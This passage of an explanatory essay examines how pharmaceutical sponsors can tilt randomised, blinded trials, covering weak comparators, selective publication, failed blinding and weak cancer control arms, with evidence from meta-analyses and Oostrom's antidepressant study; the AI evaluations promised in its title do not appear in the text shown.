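# How sponsors can bias randomised, blinded studies: evidence from drug trials and its bearing on AI developers' evaluations

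## What randomisation and blinding protect against, and what they leave to the sponsor

In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides which participants receive the treatment under test and which receive a comparator, such as a placebo, a rival drug or the usual care. If the trial is also blinded, the people taking part do not know who received what. Doctors and regulators trust such trials more than almost any other evidence about a drug. They are also expensive. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the standard guidance on how to report a trial, cites a median cost of $21.4 million for a drug company's phase 3 trial, the large, late-stage kind that usually precedes a licence. Much of that money comes from companies that hope to sell the drug. Such a company is the trial's sponsor, the party that pays for a study and usually controls its design,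 data or report.

A trial can follow every rule of randomisation and blinding and still favour its sponsor, because the sponsor has chosen the comparison treatment, the doses, the patients and the outcome measure, and has often decided what to publish. "Bias" here means a systematic tilt toward the sponsor's interest, whether or not it is intended, and does not imply fraud. Drug trials have a long and well-documented record of this problem. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because the companies that build AI systems run and publish many of the tests that other people use to judge those systems.

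### How a trial protects the comparison

Suppose a company is testing a new drug for high blood pressure on 400 patients. Half will take the new drug for twelve weeks and half will take an established one. If doctors chose who took which, they might reserve the new drug for patients who looked strong enough to try something unfamiliar, or for those whom the old drug had already failed. Either way, the groups would differ from the start, and the final readings would mix the effect of the drug with the difference between the patients. Random assignment removes this selection bias by leaving the choice to chance, with a known probability of each patient receiving each treatment. It spreads the factors that affect blood pressure across both groups, including those nobody thought to measure. Some imbalance will remain in any single trial, but because chance produced it, statisticians can calculate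 its likely size.

Randomisation works only if nobody can predict the next assignment. If the random list were pinned to the clinic wall, a doctor who saw that the next patient would get the new drug could ask a frail patient to come back on Thursday, and the groups would no longer be random. Concealed allocation prevents this by hiding each assignment from the person who enrols patients until the patient is in the trial, for instance through a central telephone service or numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes. For the same reason, Hopewell and colleagues say that assignment by alternation or date of birth, which anyone at the clinic can predict, should not be called random. In the samples of published trials that they cite, between 21% and about 40% reported an adequate way of generating the sequence, so readers often cannot check whether it was random.

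Once patients have been assigned to treatments, blinding reduces the biases that come from expectation, unequal care and measurement that favours one treatment. A patient who knows she has the new drug may report feeling better because she expects to. A doctor who knows which patients have the old drug may give them a second medicine, and a nurse may repeat a reading that disappoints her. Identical capsules keep patients and doctors from knowing who has which drug, and separate arrangements can also blind the people who measure outcomes and analyse data.

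### What the trial estimates

Write *a* for the treatment under test and *d* for its dose, *c* for the comparator and *e* for its dose, *p* for the population of patients, *y* for the outcome and *t* for the time at which the investigators measure it. Let *Y*ₜ(*a*,*d*) be the value of *y* that a patient would show at time *t* on the treatment, and *Y*ₜ(*c*,*e*) the value that the same patient would show on the comparator. The trial estimates the average difference:

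$$\Delta(a,d,c,e,p,y,t)=\mathbb{E}_p\left[Y_t(a,d)-Y_t(c,e)\right]$$

Nobody can observe both values in one patient. Random assignment gets round this. Let *Z* = 1 for patients whom chance sends to the treatment and *Z* = 0 for the rest, and let *Y* be the outcome on record. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=0]=\mathbb{E}_p[Y_t(a,d)]-\mathbb{E}_p[Y_t(c,e)]=\Delta$$

Investigators can measure the left-hand side. It equals the middle expression if two conditions hold, assuming that patients do not drop out unevenly between the groups. First, *Z* must be independent of everything about the patient, which random and concealed assignment secures. Second, *Y* must reflect the treatment rather than anyone's knowledge of it, which is the purpose of blinding. Neither condition constrains the seven letters in the brackets, which someone fixed before the first patient arrived.

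Some invented figures show how much room that leaves the sponsor. Suppose the new drug lowers blood pressure by 12 points on average, the established drug by 12 at full dose and 7 at half dose, and a placebo by 3. The true difference, Δ, is then 0 in a trial against the full dose, 5 against the half dose and 9 against the placebo. All three trials can be perfectly randomised and blinded, and can estimate their own Δ correctly.

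The population needs the same care as the comparator. *Randomised trials in context* (Pearce, Raman and Turner, 2015) sets out the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's argument that a successful trial is good evidence that the treatment helped some of the people in it, and that a claim about anyone else needs further evidence. Others reply that such evidence is often easy to find, and that readers should assume a result applies to other patients unless they have a specific reason to doubt it. Both sides still need someone who knows the disease to judge whether the trial's patients resemble those a doctor would treat.

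Randomisation and blinding also leave the sponsor free to choose which results to publish. If a sound trial were repeated many times, its estimates would average Δ. If the sponsor publishes only the estimates that look good, the published ones will average more than Δ. In the comparison with the full-dose drug, the true difference is zero, so chance will scatter the results of several trials above and below zero. A company that publishes only the results above zero will appear to have shown an advantage that does not exist.

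### Who makes each choice

*Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* describes drug company roles that range from supplying free drugs to running the whole study and publishing it without academic authors. Companies usually take a large role when they pay for the whole trial. *Marketing trials, marketing tricks* finds 68 trials fully funded by the manufacturer in a set of 194, and the company took part in the design of 82% of them, the analysis of 83% and the reporting of 76%. A survey of trial authors, cited by Hopewell and colleagues and covering 200 wholly industry-funded trials, gives similar figures for analysis (73%) and reporting (87%). *Marketing trials, marketing tricks* argues that the word "sponsor" should be dropped because a company in this position is really the trial's proprietor and author.

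The choices come in a fairly regular order, starting with which question to study. For a commercial drug, the company decides this, and it has little reason to pay for research it cannot profit from. Pearce and colleagues relay the example of exercise, which nobody can patent. Some evidence suggests that it treats depression as well as drugs do, but few trials have examined it.

The protocol, the written plan of the trial, then fixes the comparator, the doses, the patients and the outcomes. In cancer research, according to *Conflict of interest in academic oncology*, the company often decides or heavily influences the protocol's precise wording, and to lead the trial, academics sometimes accept design features they might not have chosen. But an ethics committee can turn a protocol down, a regulator can press for a particular comparator or outcome, and a steering committee should sign the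 protocol before any patient enters. Ordinary scientific reasons also shape these choices. A placebo shows whether a drug works at all. A noninferiority trial, which tests only whether a drug is not much worse than an existing one, suits a product whose advantage is convenience. Strict entry criteria keep out patients whom the drug might harm. Local doctors then decide which eligible patients to invite.

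The analysis follows a separate plan, which the steering committee should sign before the dataset closes. Trials differ in who then does the analysis. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 600 trials, some with company funding and some without. Industry analysts worked on 46.6% of them and were the only analysts on 20.8%.

The next decision is whether to publish. The sponsor often owns the data, and academic authors often work under limits on what they may publish. *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research* (Dickersin and Chalmers, 2010) concludes from surveys of investigators that almost all unpublished studies remain unpublished because nobody submitted them, and only a small share because editors rejected them.

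Finally, the sponsor can influence how the paper is worded. In some company-funded cancer trials, a medical writer gives the lead investigator a first draft that already contains the key conclusions. Readers can learn little about this from the list of authors. Of the 600 most-cited trials, 59% had at least one author from industry, but only 4.5% had an industry first author. Funding statements are not much more help. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 200 trials published in 2015, in which 178 had a funding statement but half of the publications did not report what the funder had done.

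An academic principal investigator, the researcher who nominally leads the trial, may not be a reliable check on all this. *Stakeholder views about the responsibilities of principal investigators*, a survey conducted in repeated rounds, found that people in the field regard the investigator's leadership as less central to industry-funded trials than to publicly funded ones. The survey collected opinions about the role and did not measure what investigators do.

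### Wrong answers, chosen questions and fraud

If someone can foresee the assignments or the blinding fails, a trial's estimate can miss Δ systematically and so give a wrong answer to the trial's own question. Jefferson (2020), in *Sponsorship bias in clinical trials*, describes a possible case of failed blinding. In 2010 the drug company Roche published a placebo-controlled trial of the influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) in 395 volunteers, which it described as double blind. But manufacturing certificates among the regulatory documents described drug and placebo capsules of the same size with caps of different colours. Jefferson concludes that the trial could not have been double blind. He says the mismatch may have been a simple error, and that no editor or peer reviewer could have found it.

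A sponsor can also bias a study by choosing a question for the answer it will give, and better blinding would not prevent this. The answer can still be correct, as the 5-point result in the half-dose trial above is. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, thought companies get favourable results mainly this way. In *Medical Journals Are an Extension of the Marketing Arm of Pharmaceutical Companies* (2005), he cited a systematic review that found industry-funded studies technically as good as others, and often better. Pearce and colleagues report the same of blinding and concealment in particular. These strengths are real, but the usual tools for rating bias concentrate on matters such as assignment and blinding, so a trial against a half-dosed rival can pass them all.

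Smith listed eight methods. Three alter the comparator or its dose. Another is to run a trial too small to reveal a difference from a competitor, which leaves Δ unchanged but widens the uncertainty around it, so that an inferior drug can pass for an equal. Three more consist of publishing only the endpoints, centres or subgroups that came out well, and the last is to present the result in its most impressive form, such as a relative rather than an absolute reduction in risk. None of the eight requires reporting a false number. His essay is partly an inference, though, because technically sound trials with favourable results would also be expected if companies put forward better drugs, and Pearce and colleagues themselves warn against taking the account of industry bias too far.

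Fraud means inventing or falsifying data, or knowingly misdescribing what happened. Smith considered it too crude for companies to bother with, and thought peer review might catch it. Smith's view of peer review now looks optimistic, because Hopewell and colleagues note growing concern about trials whose fraud becomes evident only when someone inspects the raw data.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a sponsor chose a question for its answer or the question just happened to suit it, because the only difference is the sponsor's intention. Medical ethics offers a partial test. Investigators should randomise patients only in a state of equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better, and a sponsor who can predict the winner is no longer in that state. But a trial can have an uncertain result and still be of little use. The researcher Alessandro Liberati found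 107 comparative trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in a public registry. Of these, 58 measured survival, 10 made it the main outcome and none compared two active treatments head to head. Even if every trial was flawless, a patient could not have learned from them which drug would keep her alive longest. Liberati blamed companies, academics' own incentives and the way institutions set research priorities.

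### Early warnings

Torald Sollmann was a physician on the American Medical Association's Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, which judged manufacturers' claims for their remedies. In *The Crucial Test of Therapeutic Evidence* (1917), he described a company that had submitted a prominent doctor's letter praising its iodine preparation. When the Council asked for the doctor's records, he replied that he had not gone far enough to draw any useful conclusion, had told the company so, and had returned about five-sixths of the capsules. Sollmann urged a "blind test", in which an observer has to tell the drug from an inactive or rival preparation by its effects alone. He also wanted companies to submit their clinical reports to independent review, because nobody could judge how many secret reports were trustworthy, and he warned doctors who collaborated with companies that they were establishing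 the product's "commercial value" more than its scientific value. Medicine adopted blind tests long before it adopted independent review. In *Study of information submitted by drug companies to licensing authorities* (1980), the Finnish researcher Elina Hemminki examined reports of psychotropic drug trials that companies had sent to regulators in Sweden and Finland in four separate years (566 reports, by Jefferson's account). She found that the trials were generally poor and that most had no control group. Companies had left many of the reports unpublished, and the secrecy of the submissions kept doctors from reading them, although in most respects these reports were as valuable as the published ones. Dickersin and Chalmers note that the published studies were also less likely to have recorded adverse events than the unpublished ones. Later investigators adopted Hemminki's method of comparing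 regulators' files with journal publications.

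## How much sponsorship changes reported results, and why

Hemminki could compare two versions of the same evidence because regulators held the unpublished reports. Most later researchers had only the journals, so they sorted published studies by funder and counted how often each group favoured the product. They wanted to measure the sponsorship effect, which is the difference in a product's reported performance between studies its maker funded and comparable studies it did not fund. Few people dispute that company-funded studies favour the product more often. The disagreement is about whether those studies are comparable to the others, because a company could get better results either by biasing its studies or by having better drugs to study.

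### Counting favourable results

*Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003) pooled the early evidence from 30 studies. In 18 comparisons, the odds of a result favouring the sponsor were 4.05 times as high in company-funded research as in other research, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 2.98 to 5.51. With that odds ratio, if half of the independent studies favoured a product, about 80% of the sponsored ones would. Thirteen of the 30 studies also examined methods, and none reported that company-funded research had poorer methods. Lexchin and colleagues suggested that unsuitable comparators and publication bias might explain the difference instead. Company-funded research was also less likely to be published than other research.

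Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues extended the search to 2015 in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review drew on 75 papers, which together compare more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 27% more often than other studies (interval 17% to 37%) and favourable conclusions 34% more often (19% to 51%).

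These figures are ratios of proportions, so they can't be compared directly with the 2003 review's odds ratio of 4.05. When favourable results are common, the same difference between sponsored and independent studies gives a much larger odds ratio than ratio of proportions. If 70% of independent studies favoured the product, both reviews would imply that about 90% of sponsored studies did too. If only half of independent studies did, the older review would imply 80% and the newer one 64%. How much the reviews disagree therefore depends on how often independent studies favour the product.

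Lundh and colleagues also compared sponsored and other trials on the usual marks of quality. They found no difference in how the trials generated and concealed the random sequence, followed up patients or selected outcomes to report, and the sponsored trials were better blinded. They concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard tools for rating trials cannot detect. One clue to this bias is that sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their own results less often than other studies' did, though this finding comes from only six papers.

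All this evidence is limited because it only counts how many trials had favourable results. A trial counts as favourable if its result is statistically significant, and a slightly larger effect, or simply more patients, can make it so. The counts therefore cannot show whether sponsorship doubles a drug's apparent benefit or barely changes it. Nineteen of the 75 papers did report on the size of effects, but in ways too different for Lundh and colleagues to combine.

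Trials that compare competing brands show the effect of sponsorship more clearly, because a company that pays for one has an interest in one drug or the other. In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) examined 192 published trials that compared a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) with another statin or a different kind of drug. Where a trial compared two statins, they called the newer one the test drug. Among the 95 trials that disclosed industry funding, the odds of a significant result for the test drug were about 20 times as high when its own maker paid as when another company did, and the odds of a favourable conclusion were about 35 times as high. The confidence intervals are very wide (4 to 93 for results and 7 to 168 for conclusions), so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

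In the full sample, Bero and colleagues found no clear difference between industry-funded trials and other trials. A plausible reason is that the "industry" category includes both trials funded by the test drug's maker and trials funded by its rival's maker, and the two companies have opposing interests. Trials comparing competing antipsychotic drugs have also reached contradictory conclusions depending on which company sponsored them.

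Undisclosed funding is unlikely to explain the statin result. More than a third of the trials named no funder, but the pattern would disappear only if the comparison drug's maker had funded nearly all of those trials that favoured the test drug, and the test drug's maker had funded nearly all of those that didn't.

### Do companies simply back better drugs?

A company has good reason to find out whether a drug works before running a large trial. If it spends heavily on early research and takes only its best candidates forward, it should get favourable results more often than a public body, even if both run their trials impeccably. Benjamin Djulbegovic, who co-wrote the 2003 review, later applied this explanation to cancer trials.

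In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) settled a lawsuit with the State of New York by agreeing to make the results of all its trials public, including unpublished ones. *Treatment Success in Cancer* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) could therefore examine GSK's trials without publication bias. It compared the company's 40 late-stage cancer trials with 77 that a publicly funded Canadian group had run over the same thirty years. New treatments did significantly better than standard ones in 42% of GSK's comparisons and 25% of the Canadian ones. The gap was much wider in the trial investigators' own judgments, which favoured the new treatment in 80% of GSK's comparisons and 44% of the Canadian ones.

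Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that the higher success rate may be real, the result of careful selection, large investment and detailed knowledge of the drug. Their breakdown gives this some support. Drugs against nausea made up 74% of GSK's comparisons and 17% of the Canadian group's, and GSK's included ondansetron, a highly successful one. In anti-nausea trials alone, the two programmes had nearly the same average effect. Their average effects on overall survival were also nearly the same, although few of GSK's trials measured it. Much of the gap may therefore come from what each group chose to study.

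GSK and the Canadian group each used a placebo or no treatment as the comparator in about a fifth of their comparisons. All 11 of these GSK comparisons gave significant results, against 3 of 10 in the Canadian set. Djulbegovic and colleagues ask whether anyone was uncertain about the answer before those GSK trials began. Other possible explanations include chance and the difference between trials that test whether a drug can work and trials that test which treatment works better in practice. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right. The overall gap between the two groups had closed by the last decade of the data, either because big advances had become rarer or because criticism had changed how companies designed trials.

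Even if companies get favourable results only because they reliably pick winners, their trials conflict with equipoise, which requires uncertainty about which treatment is better. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite research in which only 3% of people would agree to randomisation if the new treatment had an 80% or better chance of success. Others reply that predictable results are a sign of efficiency, because companies have already dropped ineffective drugs.

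Selection can also explain a pattern like the one in the statin trials. According to *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings* (Naci, Dias and Ades, 2014), AstraZeneca, which makes rosuvastatin, funded every head-to-head trial of it against Pfizer's atorvastatin. If rosuvastatin lowers cholesterol more at the doses in those trials, all of them could be accurate and a count would still show the sponsor nearly always winning. Naci and colleagues therefore use "bias" only for an error in the size of the effect, not for a difference in how often trials favour the sponsor.

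They looked for such an error by combining 183 statin trials, 146 of them industry-sponsored, in a network meta-analysis, which uses indirect comparisons as well as direct ones. For example, if one trial tests drug A against a placebo and another tests drug B against a placebo, the two together give an estimate of A against B. They could then compare sponsored and unsponsored results for the same statin at the same dose. On average, the fall in LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, differed by only 1.77 mg/dL between the two groups of trials (95% credible interval from about 11 mg/dL in one direction to about 8 in the other). Sponsored trials also used placebos about as often as the others (44% against 43%).

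This is the best evidence against a general sponsorship effect, but it has limits. The interval is wide enough to include a modest bias, and Naci and colleagues concede that their statistical test had little power, though they think the close match of the results drug by drug makes up for it. They also chose an outcome that is hard to bias. A laboratory measures cholesterol in a blood sample, so the reading doesn't depend on anyone's hopes, and doctors already knew that higher doses of statins work better, which made an unfair dose harder to disguise. They could not run the same check on deaths, because companies had funded almost all the trials that counted them.

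### The same drugs under different funders

Trials of psychiatric drugs leave more room for judgement, because a clinician scores patients by observing them. The usual measure of success for an antidepressant is the share of patients whose depression score falls by at least half. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom looked for a sponsorship effect in this field. Several companies and public bodies had tested the same pairs of drugs against each other, so Oostrom could compare results for the same pair under different funders. This directly addresses the argument that sponsors' drugs do better in trials because they are better drugs.

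Her simplest example concerns the antidepressants Effexor, which Wyeth introduced in 1993, and Prozac, which Eli Lilly sold. Wyeth was the sole funder of fourteen trials comparing the two, and Effexor came out ahead in twelve. It came out ahead in one of the three trials with other funding. All seventeen were double blind and used the same standard outcomes. If Wyeth had backed these trials only because Effexor was better than Prozac, Effexor should have done equally well when someone else paid. But three trials are very few, and even if the funder made no difference, a split at least this favourable to Wyeth would turn up about one time in eight.

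Oostrom therefore applied the same reasoning to 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, with 1,215 treatment arms between them. (An arm is a group of patients assigned to the same treatment.) She estimated the equation

$$y_{ij}=\alpha+\beta\,\text{Sponsor}_{ij}+X_{ij}\gamma+G_{d(i),p(j)}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *y* is how well the drug in arm *i* of trial *j* did relative to the placebo or, if there was none, the least effective arm. *Sponsor* equals 1 if the drug's maker or marketer had a stake in the trial, usually by funding it or employing an author. *X* covers the year of publication and the rating scale, and ε is the unexplained remainder. *G* gives each drug its own baseline in each pairing, so it accounts for any real superiority of Effexor over Prozac and, separately, over a placebo. β then measures how much Effexor's advantage over the same drug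 or placebo changes when Effexor's maker is involved.

In sponsored trials of paroxetine, for example, 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to a placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker's sponsorship, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The advantage was therefore 14 points larger with sponsorship. However, Oostrom's online appendix lists 29 sponsored arms in this comparison and only one unsponsored arm, and the evidence for many other individual drugs is also thin. The overall pattern is more persuasive, since the difference favoured the sponsor in 4 of 5 sets of placebo trials, 18 of 25 sets of trials comparing antidepressants and 9 of 12 sets comparing antipsychotics.

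Over the full sample, sponsorship raised a drug's reported advantage by 0.17 standard deviations, almost half the average advantage of 0.35. A sponsored drug was also 10 percentage points more likely to show a significant benefit, on a base of 24%, and 28 points more likely to be the best in its trial, on a base of 39%.

The effect was larger when Oostrom compared one company's trials with another's (0.25) than when she compared industry trials with independent ones (0.16). We would expect this if financial interests cause the effect, because a rival company has a reason to favour its own drug, whereas an independent funder has no reason to favour either. The effect was also larger for drugs that went on to sell well. This may be because sponsors bias trials more when the potential market is large, or because favourable results increase sales.

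Even among trials of the same pair, sponsored trials came about four years earlier in a drug's life than unsponsored ones. A drug may win approval partly on lucky early results that later trials fail to match. If the maker ran the early trials, that luck would look like an effect of sponsorship. Oostrom checked this by dropping every trial from before approval, and the effect fell only to about 0.15. It fell further, to 0.10, when she gave large trials more weight. In antipsychotics alone it was 0.09, which is too small to distinguish from zero in that sample. Her checks make it hard to believe that sponsors merely picked better drugs, but 0.17 is toward the upper end of what the checks support.

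### Where the difference comes from

Some of the effect could arise during a trial and some afterwards, when the sponsor decides whether to publish. Oostrom found clear signs of the latter. An extra standard deviation of advantage was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of publication for sponsored arms, but only 3 points for unsponsored arms, which could be due to chance. She then added the unpublished results back in.

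She had data from 77 unpublished trials, and adding each of them once cut the sponsorship effect by 20%. But there must be many more trials that nobody outside the companies has seen. To estimate how many, she took 163 antidepressant trials entered in a public registry between 2006 and 2010 and found results for only 23%, or roughly one in four. If each known unpublished trial represents four unpublished trials, the effect falls by about 50%. If there are four trials for every one in her whole sample, published or not, and all the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones, the effect falls by about 90%. She calculated this last figure by entering each unpublished trial nineteen times.

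Oostrom concludes that publication bias explains most of the effect, though she calls her calculation back-of-the-envelope, with large errors. Only the 20% figure is based on trials whose results she could see. The higher figures depend on the results of trials she couldn't see, and a company might have left some of those unpublished for reasons unrelated to the results. It seems safe to say that unpublished trials account for a substantial part of the sponsorship effect in these drugs, but not to give a single figure for it.

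Her evidence on trial design also needs careful reading. She used each trial's size, length, dose and dropout rate, and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness, to predict how well each drug should do, then checked whether sponsors had chosen conditions that favoured their own drugs. These choices explained only 4% of the sponsorship effect, but the 95% interval runs from -38% to 45%, so design could explain nearly half of the effect, or sponsors' designs could have worked against them. Patients' sex was missing for 45% of arms and dose for 23%. She filled the gaps with averages, which makes real differences harder to detect. She had no data on how closely staff monitored patients, what other illnesses patients had or how willing they were to keep taking the drug.

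A dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy for depression, shows why such details matter. An independent analysis in 1996 found that the herb worked better than a placebo in mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial and concluded that the herb did not work in major depression. According to Oostrom, the trial's researchers had criticised the earlier studies for using inadequate antidepressant doses and for blinding that might have let patients work out which treatment they were getting. Critics answered that Pfizer's trial had enrolled seriously depressed people, whom even the herb's keenest supporters did not expect it to help.

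The 4% excludes any effect of the choice of comparator. In the notation for what a trial estimates, Δ(*a*,*d*,*c*,*e*,*p*,*y*,*t*), Oostrom's method holds the treatment *a* and the comparator *c* fixed. This rules out better drugs as an explanation, but it also removes any advantage a sponsor gains by choosing a weak comparator. If a company tested its drug only against weak comparators and reported every result honestly, her main estimate would show no sponsorship effect.

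Oostrom also examined the choice of comparator, measuring how well each trial's comparator had done in all its other trials. When she held only the sponsored drug fixed, the comparators in sponsored trials were weaker by 0.13 standard deviations. When she held the pair of drugs fixed, the difference vanished, as it should. So sponsors in this field do pick weaker comparators. How much they gain from this on average is less clear, because letting the comparator vary gave a sponsorship effect of 0.18, almost the same as her main estimate.

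Recent trials of biologic drugs, which come from living organisms, suggest a larger role for the comparator. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (Gazendam, Slawaska-Eng and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 157 trials from three leading journals. The main result was positive in 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of the rest, and the industry-funded trials more often used a placebo or no comparator. The 18-point gap narrowed to 14 points among trials with an active comparator and 9 points among those without one. Neither of these smaller gaps was statistically significant, but the groups were small and the comparison was not planned in advance, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

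If unpublished trials cause much of the sponsorship effect, it should shrink when companies can no longer hide a trial's existence. In 2005, leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. Oostrom estimated the effect at 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to then and about 0.07 in later ones, a statistically significant fall. She also compared registered trials with unregistered ones and found an effect of 0.19 in the unregistered trials and roughly zero in the registered ones. That comparison is weaker evidence, because only 12% of the arms came from registered trials and the difference was significant only at the looser 10% level.

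Registration was one of several changes. A 2007 American law required companies to report results, and publication became more common generally. Some of the decline may also have started earlier, since Oostrom found that leaving out trials from before 1991 reduced the overall effect to 0.10. The timing supports her account of publication bias but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from registration. Many widely used antidepressants, including Prozac, reached the market long before any of these rules, so the older and more flattering trials still make up much of the evidence on them.

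Sponsorship may also affect results when side effects undermine the blinding. Even if the drug and placebo capsules look identical, a patient or clinician who notices a dry mouth or insomnia may guess who is taking the drug. That guess can change the result in a trial that measures outcomes by the clinician's judgement. For this to produce a sponsorship effect, clinicians in the manufacturer's trials would have to favour the drug more after guessing than clinicians in other trials do, because a drug has the same side effects whoever pays for the trial.

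The evidence that lost blinding contributes to the sponsorship effect is indirect and tentative. Oostrom found a larger sponsorship effect in trials against a placebo (0.27), where side effects should reveal the most about who got the drug, than in trials between two active drugs (0.12). But drugs also have a larger average advantage over a placebo than over another drug, and sponsorship accounts for about half of the advantage in both kinds of trial. The difference between the two estimates is also small enough to be due to chance. In trials comparing one statin with another, Bero and colleagues found that the odds of a significant result for the newer drug were 72% lower when blinding was adequate. They also cite earlier work in which poor double blinding exaggerated treatment effects by 17%. Those figures concern how well investigators set up the blinding, but side effects can still reveal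 the treatment even when the blinding is set up well. A proper test would involve asking patients and clinicians to guess the treatment, then checking whether the sponsorship effect is larger in the trials where they guess correctly.

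## Choosing what the drug is compared with

Oostrom's main estimate leaves out whatever a sponsor gains by choosing a weak comparator, and that choice alone can determine a trial's result. *Comparator bias* (Mann and Djulbegovic, 2012) cites a meta-analysis of COX-2 inhibitors, a class of arthritis painkiller. Patients on these drugs had heart attacks, strokes and similar events 1.57 times as often as patients on the older drug naproxen (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.03), but 0.92 times as often as patients on diclofenac, another older drug (0.81 to 1.05). Both figures can be right because diclofenac appears to carry much the same risk of these events as COX-2 inhibitors.

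The MEDAL trial compared the COX-2 inhibitor etoricoxib with diclofenac in about 34,700 patients and detected no difference in cardiovascular events. Critics cited by Mann and Djulbegovic called this result predictable and said naproxen would have been the proper comparator. Diclofenac was a widely used arthritis drug, so the comparison answered a question some doctors had, but it could not establish whether etoricoxib was safe for the heart.

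### What a win shows

Beating a placebo shows that a drug works, but in the invented blood-pressure example the new drug would do so by 9 points while being no better than the established drug. Mann and Djulbegovic describe a review of 102 trials of biologic drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, 81 of which used a placebo. Of the 63 trials in patients with very active disease, 54 gave the control group a placebo or a treatment already known not to work, so more than 9,000 patients went without potentially helpful treatment. A doctor who wants to know which biologic is best has to compare them indirectly, through their results against placebos.

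A win against an outdated or weak treatment can mislead readers more, because it looks like the comparison a doctor needs. Three of four large industry-sponsored trials of newer blood-pressure drugs used atenolol as the comparator, although earlier evidence had shown atenolol to be inferior to a low dose of a thiazide diuretic, an older type of drug. Beating atenolol did not show that the newer drugs were better than the diuretic. (A good rival at the wrong dose gives a sponsor a similar advantage.)

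To learn whether patients should switch to a new drug, researchers have to test it against the best treatment patients can already get. A sponsor has good reason to avoid this trial, since it could spend millions of dollars showing that a competitor's product is better. It avoids that risk if it tests the new drug against one of its own, because it keeps the sale whichever does better. Such a trial may still matter to patients, for instance if it shows that a monthly injection works as well as a weekly one.

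Lathyris and colleagues (2010), in *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials*, measured how often companies test only their own products. They examined 577 randomised trials registered in 2006 and involving the 15 companies that sponsored the most trials. Of these, 82% had only one industry sponsor, and in 67% all the products tested belonged to one company. The 67% is partly due to placebo trials, which usually involve only one company's product. But even among the 285 trials that compared a drug with a different active treatment, 47% tested only one company's products.

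The other half of the 285 trials included treatments from outside the sponsoring company, but most of these trials were still paid for by one company. Only 18 of the 285 compared different companies' drugs and had more than one industry sponsor. Lathyris and colleagues counted registered trials, so failure to publish results cannot explain the pattern. Companies have an innocent reason for it, since each needs evidence about its own drug to get a licence. As a result, though, nobody with the money to run trials has a strong interest in finding out which of several licensed drugs is best.

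### Control arms in cancer trials

Leaving a cancer patient untreated can be fatal, so disputes about control groups in cancer trials are usually over whether patients received the treatment that a well-informed doctor would have given. In *Analysis of Control Arm Quality in Randomized Clinical Trials Leading to Anticancer Drug Approval*, Hilal, Sonbol and Prasad (2019) checked this for cancer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between January 2013 and July 2018. They compared each control arm with the treatment recommended one year before the trial began enrolling, so that they would not blame a sponsor for later advances. Of 95 approvals based on randomised trials, 16 (17%) rested on a trial with a suboptimal control arm. Most of these trials gave the control group a drug already known to be inferior or did not allow a better combination. In four, doctors could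 choose the control treatment, but only from a list that left out a recommended drug.

Fifteen of the 16 trials were international. Recommended drugs are unavailable or unaffordable in many countries, which may explain some of the poor control arms. But large cancer trials are often international, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the trials behind the other approvals were international. Even where availability explains the choice of control, the results are no more useful to an American patient who can get the better drug.

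Other counts are slightly lower. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials of investigational cancer drugs in China*, found suboptimal control arms in 60 of 453 trials (13%), and cite an earlier count of 43 in 387 trials from major journals (11%). Among their trials with public results, all 12 with a suboptimal control were positive, compared with 78 of the 93 others. This difference would be expected if weak controls made success more likely, but 12 trials are too few to rule out chance.

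The counts above compare trials with treatment guidelines, whereas *Performance of Control Arms in Trials Leading to FDA Cancer Drug Approvals* (Viggiano, Salomone and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the sponsors' own predictions. To decide how many patients a trial needs, its planners must predict how long patients in the control arm will live before their cancer grows. In 24 of 72 trials that led to approvals, the control arm did worse than predicted, and the prediction lay above the confidence interval for the actual result. The control arm did better than predicted in only 8.

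Poor treatment in the control arm would produce this imbalance, but so would the way the trials were chosen. A new drug looks better when the control group happens to do badly, so such trials are more likely to end in approval. Planners may also have relied on older trials with healthier patients. Whatever the cause, part of the new drug's advantage in these trials may have come from an unusually poor result in the control group.

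The treatment given to a control arm can also be adequate at first but become inadequate when patients relapse. This matters most when a company already has a drug that works in advanced cancer and wants to show that patients should take it earlier. The company must then show that taking the drug early is better than taking it after a relapse. If the control patients never receive the drug, the trial instead compares taking it early with never taking it.

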